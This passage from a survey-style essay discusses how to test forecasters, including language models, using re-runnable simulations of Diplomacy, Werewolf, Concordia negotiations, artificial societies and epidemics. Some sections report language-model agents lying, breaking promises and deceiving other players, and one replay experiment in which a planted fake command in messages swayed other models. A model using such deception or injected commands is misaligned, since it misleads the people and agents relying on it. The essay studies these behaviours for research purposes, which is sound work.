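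Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had very little effect. But even lies succeeded only 11% of the time. In another version of the experiment, Turkey could plant a fake command in its messages, and this shifted the labels more than twice as far as the best ordinary appeal did.

The labels started at the bottom of the scale, so any random change counted as a success. The experiment had no control in which Turkey made no appeal, but the three weak appeals serve as a rough one. Since they moved few listeners, random changes can't explain much of the advantage of lies and apologies. The small number of trials is a bigger problem. If the true success rate is 11%, 20 independent observations have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Each trial had several listeners, which helps, but their reactions weren't independent because they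 were all responding to the same Turkey.

The replays also stopped after the talks, so they don't show whether anyone who had softened towards Turkey actually stopped attacking it.

### Adding a forecaster

This experiment measured the effects of appeals, but nobody had to predict them. Apparently no one has published a test in which forecasters predict the results of such replays, though building one would take few additions to this experiment.

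Suppose Russia and Turkey are at war in the spring of 1920. The evaluator asks how likely Russia is to attack a Turkish-held territory that spring if the talks take their normal course, and how likely an attack is if Turkey opens with an apology. Attacks are better outcomes to forecast than labels because the game engine records every order, so nobody has to interpret what happened.

The evaluator should write the apology herself and show forecasters its exact words. If she only instructed the model playing Turkey to apologize, forecasters would also have to guess what it would write, and every replay would test a different apology. After this opening message, the model can continue the conversation on its own.

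The world report would contain the map, past orders, earlier messages and the name of the model playing each power. It should leave out the private diaries, because a forecaster who could read a player's intentions would not have to judge what that player was likely to do. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of repeated games between language models, found that most of the agents that broke a commitment had already described the intended breach in their private plans. The Diplomacy software also prompts players to note whether they intend to carry out the moves they have agreed to.

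The evaluator then replays the phase 100 times in each of three branches: one unaltered, one with the apology, and one with a placebo message that has no strategic content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) used similar controls when it replayed single rounds of a game, deleting the partner's message in one condition and replacing it with fixed dummy text in another.

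Say Russia attacks in 70 of the unaltered replays and 50 of those with the apology. The measured effect is −20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068

A forecaster who predicted a drop from 75% to 65% gets the effect wrong by 10 points, for a squared error of 0.01. Someone who predicted no effect gets 0.04. Luck in the replays adds about 0.0046 to both scores on average, so the evaluator can subtract it.

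The 300 replays would cost less than $25 at the price Duffy and colleagues report for small models, and 50 such situations would cost less than $1,250. The evaluator needs many situations from different games, because a forecaster might have been lucky about one war. She should also include ordinary positions, because what works when everyone wants to destroy Turkey may not work between two neutral neighbours.

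A test of single phases can't show whether a truce lasts. Following each replay to the end of the game would show this, but it would require most of the computation that Critical State Analysis saves.

### Which changes are worth asking about?

Some changes to a conversation have almost no effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this in Werewolf, a game in which seven players try to vote out the two secret werewolves among them. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, rewrote one speaker's messages in simpler or richer English without changing the content, and replayed the day.

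Even with no rewriting, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. Rewriting in simpler or richer English raised this by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The increase was about four points compared with a neutral paraphrase, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Players' trust in the speaker didn't change. Rewordings of this kind would therefore make good placebos for a forecasting test.

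The 14.2% also indicates how predictable the players are. If a player chooses between two suspects and picks the first with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), is half of that, or about 0.07. It would be 0.25 if votes were coin flips, so a good forecaster can do much better than chance.

Li and colleagues also found a partial substitute for shared seeds. The control and the altered replay reuse the same stored model responses up to the speaker's first rewritten message, so no random difference can arise before the change.

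Other designs reduce the noise further. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* compares the model's probabilities of choosing each option, which are more informative than a single choice. These probabilities are harder to compare in Diplomacy, where a model reasons at length before writing several orders. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation simulator, a program settles the counterpart's action and price, and a language model only puts them into words, so the wording can't change the deal. But the forecaster then has to predict a program's rule, which is a different task from predicting how a language model will respond to an apology.

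### Will they keep their word?

Promises make good forecasting questions because the next orders show whether a player kept them. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made when playing France, and judge whether France's next orders honoured them. These are the shares of promises broken:

| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
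| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

A forecaster should at least beat these base rates. Anyone who knows only that Mistral-Small has promised support can forecast 76% and expect a Brier score of about 0.18.

The paper calls these "betrayal rates", but some of the betrayals may have been mistakes. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. Support orders are complicated to write and often went wrong, which could partly explain why promises of support look so unreliable. The rates also come from only eight games per model, and repeated judgements of the same messages agreed only moderately. A forecasting test could avoid the judge by asking about a specific order,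 such as whether France's army in Burgundy will support the attack on Munich.

Base rates from one setting can also mislead in another. In *When Agents Lie*, every model ranged from breaking almost no commitments to breaking almost all of them, depending on which of six games it played. A player's potential gain seems to matter at least as much as its general honesty.

Wongkamjan and colleagues built this idea into a lie detector for Diplomacy. Suppose Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises a move in return. The detector uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player to compare hypothetical orders:

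- *Bait* is how much Italy would gain by accepting if Austria kept its word.
- *Switch* is how much worse off Italy would be if it accepted and Austria then broke its word.
- *Edge* is how much Austria would gain if Italy accepted while Austria followed its own plan.

A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, who had marked 80 of them as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but it missed about three quarters of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now old, flagged 45.5% of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

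The detector evaluates offers in games that have already been played, and another program estimates its counterfactuals instead of replaying the games. The three numbers would still be a useful baseline on their own in a forecasting test. If a language model that reads all the messages can't beat a forecast based only on what each side stands to gain, reading the messages hasn't improved its forecasts.

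They also suggest better "what if" questions. The evaluator could remove a Turkish army from the border, instead of changing what Turkey says, and ask whether Russia would still keep its promise not to attack.

### Negotiations without a board

Most negotiations have no game engine. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, simulates them in text, with a "game master" like the one in a tabletop role-playing game. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the game master generates every part of the story that the players' voluntary actions don't determine.

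In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which 25 teams entered agents. In one scenario, merchants haggle over the price of fruit. In another, the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and must also satisfy their own villagers. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The contest scored agents on how well they achieved mutual gains, not on whether they could predict each other.

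An evaluator could turn these scenarios into forecasting questions. The organizers designed background players with recognizable habits, such as stubbornness or naive altruism, so an intervention could replace a stubborn merchant with one who cooperates only if others do. They also kept some players and scenarios secret until the final evaluation, where several teams said their agents did much worse than in development. A forecasting test should also hold back some players, or forecasters may learn only the habits of the players they have already seen.

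The contest used an older version of Concordia. Since version 2.0.0, released in July 2025, users have been able to save a simulation after every turn and reload it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025). Version 2.0.1, released three days later, could also save and restore the component that holds a player's latest observations. A negotiation branched in version 2.0.0 may therefore have resumed without the merchants' record of the last offer, so it is worth checking.

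Concordia has another source of noise. When a language model serves as game master, it may produce different outcomes for the same ambiguous event in two replays, so a forecaster has to predict the game master as well as the merchants. Diplomacy avoids this because its rules determine the outcome of every event.

### The answer belongs to one listener

Even if apologies work on Mistral-Small, they may fail on another model. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. Models can behave very differently in the same game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), where one agent knows which room is deadly, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. Knowing who made a model didn't help much in predicting its rate of deception, which ranged from 59% to 100% among Claude models and from 6% to 90% among GPT models.

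A model may also treat different opponents differently. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi K2, playing France, made demands on a weaker model playing Italy, then invaded even though Italy had fully complied. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople when o3, a stronger model, demanded it, although Turkey could have defended itself. These are only two games, but they are a reason to specify all the players in a question, not just the listener.

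Some effects do carry over from one model to another. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) replayed what people had said to an AI assistant about a board game, with small changes. Changing a question about what to do next into one about the move just played raised the share of replies that reported on the board from 16% to 94%. The effects held up in replays of the same conversations with four assistants from three providers. An evaluator can likewise replay an apology to Russia with four different models playing Russia. If all four attack less often, the forecasting question is about apologies in general, but if only one does, it is mainly about that model.

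### Forecasting a copy of oneself

When the forecaster and the listener are the same model, the forecaster could answer by considering what it would do itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained other models on records of the same behaviour. Each model tested predicted its own behaviour more accurately than other models predicted it. The paper argues that the self-predicting models must have used some knowledge of themselves that wasn't in the training data.

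*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival explanation from other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, and the researchers found that being the same model gave no advantage beyond that similarity.

For a forecasting test, the trouble is the same under both explanations. A model could predict its own copies well and still be a poor judge of a human negotiator or an unfamiliar model. The evaluator can measure the advantage by having two models forecast both themselves and each other. Here are some invented Brier scores:

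| | Model A plays Russia | Model B plays Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A forecasts | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Model B forecasts | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The average score is 0.205 when a model forecasts the other one and 0.165 when it forecasts itself, so the advantage of forecasting itself is 0.04. Comparing these averages cancels out any differences in the two models' general forecasting skill and in how predictable they are when playing Russia. When ranking forecasters, it is simplest to leave out the questions in which a model forecasts itself.

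### Forecasters who also play

A player's forecast can change what it predicts. If Turkey expects a Russian attack, it may move its fleet towards Russia, and Russia may attack in response. The forecast then looks accurate even if Russia had no plans to attack before the fleet moved.

Scoring can make this worse. Suppose Russia has a 30% chance of attacking if Turkey stays peaceful and an 80% chance if Turkey mobilizes. A Turkish player who stays peaceful and forecasts 30% expects a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. One who mobilizes and forecasts 80% expects a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Both forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated, but a player who cared only about the score would mobilize, even though that makes an attack more likely.

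*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play out nuclear crises and predict their opponent's next action every turn. Each action had a value on an escalation ladder, where 1,000 was strategic nuclear war. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These figures don't reliably rank the three as forecasters, because each model's own moves influenced what its opponent did next, and a model could have reduced its error by playing in a way that made its opponent more predictable.

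The safest remedy is to use forecasters who don't play and to hide their forecasts from the players. To test how well a player understands its opponents, the evaluator can freeze the phase, collect the player's forecasts for several possible Turkish moves, and then impose each move in its own branch, so that the player's forecast can't influence which move Turkey makes. Even being asked for a forecast might make a player more suspicious, so the evaluator should run the branches from a save made before she asked.

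## What can simulated epidemics, economies and societies test?

Most policy questions concern thousands of people who react to one another, so a forecaster can't think about those people one at a time, the way they could with the seven players in Diplomacy. Researchers study such crowds with agent-based simulations, and even a tiny one can have surprising results.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot. Each person is an agent with one rule, which is to join once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other person, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody starts rioting, then the person who needs one other joins, then the person who needs two, until all 100 are rioting. But if a single agent is changed, so that the person who needed one other rioter needs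 two, only the first person riots.

The size of the riot emerges from how the agents' rules interact, and no single agent's rule specifies it. With more complicated rules, the only practical way to find it is to run the simulation. The two crowds are also almost identical on average, so a forecaster who knew only what the typical member was like would expect riots of the same size.

### Fitting a simulation to data

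Researchers who simulate a real crowd don't know the rule each person follows, so they *calibrate* the simulation, which means adjusting its unknown numbers until its output matches the records.

Several sets of numbers may match the records equally well but produce very different "what if" forecasts. Suppose the records show that one person in a crowd of 100 rioted. A simulation in which each of the other 99 would join once two people were rioting fits this, and so does one in which each would join only once 99 people were rioting. If an agitator then gets one more person to join, everybody riots in the first simulation, but only two people riot in the second.

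### Simulations as forecasters

The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman proposed using simulations to study historical "what if" questions in "Rerunning History", a 1996 chapter in a book Philip Tetlock co-edited. Scholars can build artificial states, change one condition and run the simulation again, which they can't do with real states.

Tetlock later returned to the idea with another political scientist, Ian Lustick, in the paper "The simulation manifesto". According to Lustick's *Replication Materials for “The simulation manifesto”*, the paper describes how an agent-based model of Bangladesh helped the US government shape its policy towards the country in the summer of 2013. The researchers simulated many possible futures and treated the real one as a single draw from them. If the opposition boycotted an election in 30 of 100 simulations, they would forecast a 30% chance of a boycott.

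Lustick's group has also modelled Syria between 2011 and 2014 under several altered conditions. In one, the United States retaliated after Bashar al-Assad crossed its "red line" in 2013, and in another, Iran stayed out of the war. The group used the model to estimate how each change would have affected the likelihood of civilian casualties.

These simulations are used to make forecasts about the real world, and no one can check their predictions of what would have happened in Syria without Iran. The questions in *ForecastBench-Sim*, by contrast, are about the simulated world itself.

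### Four societies with hidden rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used simulations in this second way to test social scientists. Its Ground Truth programme paid four teams to build artificial societies and two other teams to study them without knowing the rules. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe how it went for one of the research teams, their own. They gave the worlds these names:

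| World | Builders | What its inhabitants deal with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urban World | George Washington University | Work, money, friendship and disease in a city |
| Power World | Raytheon | Rival groups, regional elections and policies |
| Disaster World | University of Southern California | Hurricanes and the risks they bring |
| Conflict World | Wright State research institute | Insurgency, food shortages and unrest |

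The programme lasted 30 months and had three rounds, with more complicated worlds each time. Every round set three tasks:

- *Explain.* Researchers drew a diagram of everything that mattered in a world and what caused what. Evaluators scored it by how many of the true features and causal links it contained. A trivial link counted about as much as an important one.
- *Predict.* Researchers forecast what would happen just after their data ended, for example over the next seven simulated days. Some questions were "what if" questions, such as what would happen next year if a certain event occurred tomorrow.
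- *Prescribe.* Researchers chose interventions to raise or lower some quantity, such as the number of friendships. The builders then applied the interventions and measured the result.

In the first two rounds, the researchers started with a small part of the data and had to request the rest. Each request had to resemble a real research method, such as a survey with specified questions. An evaluation team passed requests and data between the researchers and the builders so that neither group knew who was in the other. The builders sometimes had to guess what a request meant.

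The researchers could also ask for experiments, which the rules of FOCUS had forbidden. But Graziul and colleagues considered experiments too risky for most of the project, because answers took a long time to arrive and the team didn't yet know enough about the worlds to choose what to vary.

### Finding 200 people who will make friends

One task in Urban World shows how prescribing worked. The researchers had to pick 200 inhabitants who would live for 30 days with everybody else removed. The aim was to give them as many friends as possible in the last week. The team could try out four selections before submitting its answer:

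| Way of picking the 200 people | Average number of friends |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 5.05 |
| Trial 1: same mix of age, education and income as the population | 6.15 |
| Trial 2: matched sample, to reveal other influences such as location | 5.87 |
| Trial 3: geographic closeness | 6.36 |
| Trial 4: clusters of homes, weighted by how many friends the residents had | 15.04 |
| Final submission: a variation on trial 4 | 14.10 |

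The final group had almost three times as many friends as the random one, a clear success. But the team found the method partly by trial and error, after three earlier ideas that drew on theories of how people become friends had barely helped. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of re-running a world than for the researchers' foresight. A ministry would also do better if it could try four policies on copies of its city before choosing one than if it had to get it right the first time.

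The team also held contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes, and 686 people registered. Contestants suggested causes ranging from boredom to volcanic eruptions, but had trouble producing complete solutions. One submitted a clustering method for the friendship task, which persuaded the researchers that their fourth trial was on the right track.

### Misleading labels and a missing meal

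The researchers' knowledge of real societies often misled them. In Urban World, a variable called "has Child" meant only that a person had higher expenses, but research teams inferred from it that the inhabitants lived in families. The builders renamed their variables for the next round to prevent such mistakes.

In Conflict World, the team assumed that the inhabitants pursued fixed goals as well as they could. Their goals changed with their experiences, and the team misread much of the data. Graziul and colleagues say the rules were fairly intuitive once the builders revealed them, and think they would have understood the rules earlier if they could have interviewed the inhabitants.

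They also thought that people in Urban World made friends by seeking out others like themselves, but it seems that similar people went to the same places and met there. Both explanations fit the fact that friends resemble each other, but the effect of an intervention depends on which one is right. Closing a popular meeting place should prevent many friendships if people meet by chance, and far fewer if they look for each other.

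In the last round, the researchers received all the hundreds of gigabytes of data the builders had generated. They still missed how Urban World's inhabitants ate, which turned out to be crucial to how disease spread. They had thought eating was obvious from other behaviour, such as entering a restaurant.

This is the best support for Graziul and colleagues' conclusion that big data isn't useful for policy without context. By context they mean knowing what exists in a society, how its members see their own situation, and what the labels in the data refer to. Researchers can't get this context by collecting more data if they don't know what to look for.

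The team's good results show that full understanding isn't always necessary, though. In the last round, it predicted Urban World less well than it had expected to, but its prescriptions worked even though it based them on little more than logic and rough estimates of which interventions were stronger. Choosing among policies requires less than predicting next week's disease cases, because the team only has to know which policy works best rather than get many quantities right at once.

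Graziul and colleagues acknowledge that the problem with labels may come partly from the programme itself. In a real census, a person recorded as having a child does have one. But the problem matters for anyone who writes world reports for a forecasting test, because calling a simulated state a "republic" leads forecasters to expect it to behave like a real one. An evaluator could give some forecasters the usual report and others the same report with neutral names. If the forecasts differ, the forecasters are relying on what they know about real republics, which may or may not help in the game.

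### Closing workplaces in 158 counties

The forecasters in FOCUS studied PurplePox on a single fictional island. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions*, Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated Covid-19 in 158 real US counties over 168 days, from October 2020 to April 2021. They filled each county with agents whose ages, households and jobs match census data. The agents meet at home, at school, at work and by chance, and infected agents can pass on the disease before they recover.

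To calibrate each county, Mu and colleagues adjusted the weekly infection rate, the share of people infected at the start and the share of infections that officials recorded. This created the same ambiguity as in the riot example. If a county reported 200 cases, that could mean 200 infections, all recorded, or 1,000 infections, a fifth of them recorded. In the second case, more people are already immune, so closing workplaces afterwards would probably prevent fewer infections. The researchers limited the recorded share to between 20% and 100%, which reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

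The model's typical error in daily cases was about 19% of the average. But Mu and colleagues discarded counties that the model couldn't reproduce, and irregular epidemics with several waves were the hardest to fit. The benchmark therefore over-represents epidemics that followed a simpler course. Even when the model fits past cases well, its answers about what would have happened under different conditions may still be unrealistic.

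The altered runs use the same calibrated numbers but reverse each day's policy, swapping strict restrictions for lax ones and vice versa. Strict restrictions remove 75–100% of the contacts in schools or workplaces, and lax ones remove at most 25%. One dataset changes only workplace policy and leaves schools open throughout. The other covers all four combinations of real and reversed policies for schools and workplaces.

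On average, workplace restrictions prevented about 6,000 cases per 100,000 people, school restrictions about 550, and both together about 6,600. In some counties, however, restrictions increased total cases, because suppressing an early wave left more people susceptible later. A forecaster who assumes that restrictions always reduce total cases would wrongly predict a decrease in those counties.

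### Good forecasts of cases, poor forecasts of effects

Mu and colleagues tested statistical methods and neural networks, not language models. The benchmark allows for policies that stay fixed throughout, but the published results cover only policies that change over time. Here are the errors of five methods, on a normalized scale where lower is better:

| Method | Cases, one policy | Effect, one policy | Cases, two policies | Effect, two policies |
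| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density estimation | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| S-learner | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| T-learner | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| TE-CDE | 1.95 | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |

The S-learner, a single neural network that treats the policy as one more input, was the best at predicting cases under one policy but the worst at predicting the effect of changing the policy. TE-CDE, a model designed for "what if" questions, predicted effects best, although its case forecasts were very poor. Li and Ji's climate experiment showed the same mismatch between accuracy in predicting levels and accuracy in predicting effects. Mu and colleagues attribute most of the S-learner's error on effects to a few counties and dates.

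With two policies, kernel density estimation had the lowest error on effects. It is a simple method that Mu and colleagues included as a basic comparison. Its lead over the S-learner is tiny, but the result is a bad sign for the more sophisticated methods. The results also don't include a forecast that the policy changes nothing, so we can't tell whether any of these methods learned much about the interventions.

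All the methods that gave a range for the number of cases were overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true number only 35–67% of the time.

There is a little evidence on what language models know about such interventions. In *Enabling Robust Epidemic Control via LLM-Elicited Causal Discovery*, researchers asked language models how five public health measures affect an epidemic, then used the answers to guide a program that controlled a simple simulated one. The simulation had 25.8% fewer infections than when the program started with no assumptions about the measures. But the models' estimates of how strongly each measure works were less accurate than estimates from published research. This resembles the Freeciv results, where models predicted the direction of an effect better than its size.

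With some changes, the county epidemics could also test language models as forecasters. Mu and colleagues reverse the policy from the first day, so the two runs share no history that a world report could describe. It would be better to branch partway through, as *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) does. It starts several policy scenarios from the same week, with the same epidemic and random seeds, and runs each for four weeks. A forecaster who only extends the curve of past cases will then give the same answer for every scenario, which is the weakness that *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes in ordinary epidemic forecasting.

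### Disguised events

A language model might remember how Covid-19 unfolded in a particular county. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such recall for five real events, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States and the escalation of Donald Trump's tariffs. For each event, they replaced all the names and moved all the dates by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. The model reads the disguised story up to a cutoff date, then gives probabilities and dates for what happens next.

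Wang and colleagues change only the labels in what they call a "counterfactual social world", and they take the correct answers from what really happened after the cutoff. The disguised tariff dispute, for example, ends in a deal only if the real one did. SocietyBench therefore tests ordinary forecasts about the past, and a high score does not directly measure a model's ability to predict the effect of an intervention.

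GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 75 out of 100, and the others scored between 63 and 71. Always answering 50% earns 50 points on the probability questions. Wang and colleagues score those questions by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. This isn't a proper scoring rule, but they report that the models' ranking stays the same under the Brier score.

It is also unclear how well the disguise works. Restoring the real names and dates raised the probability scores by only one point on average. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models weren't relying on memory, but it could also mean that the models recognized the events despite the disguise. Shifting the dates stops a model from answering with the real date of a court ruling, but a model that remembers the ruling came 40 days after the hearing can still add 40 days to the disguised hearing date.

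### An invented economy

A language model can't rely on memory to forecast events in an invented world. Jake Prokopets has therefore proposed a test called LLMMatrix on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects. He cites a 2025 finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that GPT-4o could recall exact stock index values and economic statistics, and that neither masking the data nor telling the model to ignore its memory solved the problem. He proposes to write fictional countries in code, impose a shock such as a 5% currency depreciation, and have language models forecast the consequences, with the code then computing the correct answer.

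LLMMatrix is still a proposal with a small pilot. Its simulator has one economy with five variables, and Prokopets asked four models ten questions in the pilot. Leaving out one question, about depreciation, reversed the models' ranking, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which model is better. Prokopets reports 180 queries, although the design he describes would need 240. He wants to expand the test to at least 50 questions, six models and several economies.

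In the pilot, asking the models to reason step by step made two of them 9% and 78% less accurate and a smaller one 6% more accurate. Prokopets read their reasoning and found that they were replacing the scenario's numbers with textbook expectations, which sometimes gave the exchange rate the wrong sign. The researchers in Ground Truth made a similar mistake when they took the words "has Child" to describe a family.

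Anyone building a larger version would have to decide how much to tell the forecaster about the economy. A model given the equations only has to calculate, while one given nothing has to guess which of several respectable economic theories the simulation uses, and a wrong guess need not mean poor judgement. It would be fairer to show the model a long record of the economy, including earlier shocks, so that it could work out how this particular economy behaves.

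### Branches that nobody runs

Some tests use branching histories without simulating anything. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) takes its questions from a narrative game in which the player's choices lead to different scenes. The game's record contains the correct answer to a question like "what if she had refused?", so anyone can check it. Models handled basic social understanding relatively well but struggled with counterfactual questions. However, the game's writers decided what would follow each choice, and writers may prefer a dramatic consequence to a likely one.

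In WorldFork, the forecaster itself invents the branches. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, describe how it turns a short description of a real event into a tree of possible timelines, each with a probability, and derives a forecast from the whole tree. Suppose it considers a strike. It gives a 60% chance that talks resume, with a 70% chance of a settlement if they do and 20% if they don't. The forecast of a settlement is

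0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

Only the real strike can resolve this forecast, and its outcome tests only the 50% chance of a settlement. Someone who thought talks made no difference, and put the chance at 50% either way, would get the same score. In the tree, talks raise the chance of a settlement by 50 points, but this is another unchecked "what if" claim. Adding detail to the imagined timelines wouldn't provide any more evidence for it.

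Imagining branches may still improve ordinary forecasts. On 24 past events, WorldFork's Brier score improved from 0.282 to 0.214 with one form of branching, and to 0.205 when Wen and Gui averaged the result with a direct forecast. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But the improvement was not statistically significant, and Wen and Gui had tried several comparisons, so they present the figures only as a description of these events. On SocietyBench, however, MiroFish, a program that forecasts by simulating a social network of language-model agents, scored slightly lower than its underlying model did on its own (63.1 versus 63.4).

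In a world that can be re-run, an evaluator could check the individual branches of WorldFork's tree. She could ask WorldFork for its timelines of a simulated strike, then run one set of rollouts in which she imposes talks and another in which she prevents them. If the workers settled in about half of the rollouts in each set, the overall forecast of 50% would be right, but the forecasts of 70% with talks and 20% without them would both be wrong.

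## Does a good score show an understanding of causes?

Forecasters may predict altered branches well because they understand what the interventions cause. They may also do well by extending a trend, counting what happened in earlier games, remembering a strategy guide, running the program themselves or guessing what kind of question evaluators like to ask. Evaluators can test for each of these, but usually only if they plan for it before writing the questions.

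### Extending a trend

In the sample world report from *ForecastBench-Sim*, the Komi treasury grows from 220 gold at turn 55 to 261 at turn 60. A forecaster can extend that trend in a straight line to 507 gold at turn 90 without knowing how the Komi earn money.

In CivWorldBench, the newer Freeciv benchmark, Li and colleagues compared models' numerical forecasts with a straight line drawn through the two latest snapshots in each report. The best model, GLM 5.3, had errors about 37% smaller than the line's, while re-running the game from the full save gave errors about 68% smaller than the line's. So the better models do more than extend a straight line, but they rely heavily on the history. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next saw only the latest snapshot, its advantage over the line fell from 27% to 14%. A forecaster can also beat the line just by knowing that growth tends to level off, but that knowledge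 doesn't help predict what becoming a republic would change.

Scoring the predicted effect exposes a forecaster who only follows trends and so gives the same forecast for both branches, but not one who also adds the gift to the trend. If told that the Komi will receive 500 gold, the second forecaster predicts 1,007 gold instead of 507 and probably gets the direction right. The evaluator should therefore also ask about things that the gift can affect only through somebody's decisions, such as the number of Komi cities.

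### Counting earlier games

A forecaster can learn how often something happens from practice games like those in FOCUS. To remove this advantage, the evaluator can give everyone this base rate and score only the improvement on it. Li and colleagues did this for yes-or-no questions. For example, they asked whether a civilization would form a new alliance between turns 60 and 180, and stated in the question that this happens 26% of the time.

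The models improved only slightly on the reference forecasts. Kimi K3 improved the most, by 0.025 on the Brier score, while re-running the game suggests that an improvement of about 0.11 was possible. Without the base rates, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did worse than the base rates alone would have.

Practice with altered games makes it easier to score well without understanding causes. Someone who has seen 50 civilizations receive 500 gold can forecast the average effect for the 51st without examining it. The evaluator can use that average as the baseline to beat, or exclude some kinds of intervention from the practice games.

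Combined interventions can also test for an understanding of causes, but only if their effects interact. In the county epidemics, closing schools and workplaces together prevented almost exactly the sum of what each closure prevented alone, so a forecaster with a list of separate effects could have added them. A better test would combine a republic and a road network that each raise the chance of riches by 5 points alone but by 30 together.

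### Remembering the rules

The later turns of a Freeciv game are new to every model, but the rules and years of players' advice are public. A model may predict that a republic will get richer because it learned this from a strategy guide. This is fair, since the rules describe real causes in the game, but it doesn't show that the model could work out causes and effects in a world without a guide.

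Familiarity with chess puzzles can be enough to score well on them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) trained a tiny language model only on chess puzzles. On a large set of beginners' puzzles, the model outscored recent open models trained on chess, so a good puzzle score is poor evidence of a deeper grasp of the game.

Renaming everything is the easiest control, but models may still recognize the original. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways, one of them based on a magic square. In the usual version of that puzzle, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. When the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning triples are its rows, columns and diagonals, just as in tic-tac-toe. Models played about as well with the disguises as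 without them, and their written reasoning showed that they often recognized the game. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether they reasoned well or recognized tic-tac-toe and remembered how to play it.

Testing the model in a changed world is a stronger control. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses two chess variants: Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which White has only pawns and Black has a different objective. Memorized openings are of little use in either variant.

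CivWorldBench includes 250 worlds whose settings differ from those of its basic set, and nine of the eleven models were slightly worse at predicting the direction of effects in these worlds. This is weak evidence about whether the models rely on memory, because the worlds also differ in map size, difficulty and number of civilizations, and the alternative ruleset that about half of them use is also public.

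In another, more informative task, Li and colleagues asked the models to classify each world's hidden settings as low, medium or high from the report. These settings determine how often disasters strike and how much growth and research cost, and each world has its own, so no guide could reveal them. The models were right 34–50% of the time, while always naming the most common class would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70% when it had the manual and tools described earlier. The models may therefore have lacked the formulas needed to interpret the evidence, rather than the ability to use them.

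### Familiar laws and altered ones

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of familiar and altered rules. It pairs simulated systems that follow a published scientific law with systems that follow a changed version of it, for example with a different exponent. It also checks that the correct formula for one system fails on the other, because otherwise a model could pass by reproducing the published law.

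In the main comparison, nine models saw four observations and had to find the law. Success required accurate predictions on new inputs and exactly the right formula. The models succeeded between 18% and 67% of the time on 20 classic laws, but never on the altered versions.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. In another task, the models received a formula containing both laws and had to work out which one applied. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 88% of the altered systems and 82% of the originals, so it readily accepted unfamiliar laws when given them. It couldn't come up with the law from four observations, partly because the changes often make a law more complicated and would be hard to work out even for someone who had never seen the original.

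Memory clearly helped with the original classic laws, though. Astra's predictions for them scored 0.64 without any observations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A forecasting test could include the same control by asking some forecasters about an intervention without showing them the world report. If they do as well as the forecasters who saw it, the scores don't show that those forecasters used the report.

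### A correction in the middle of a game

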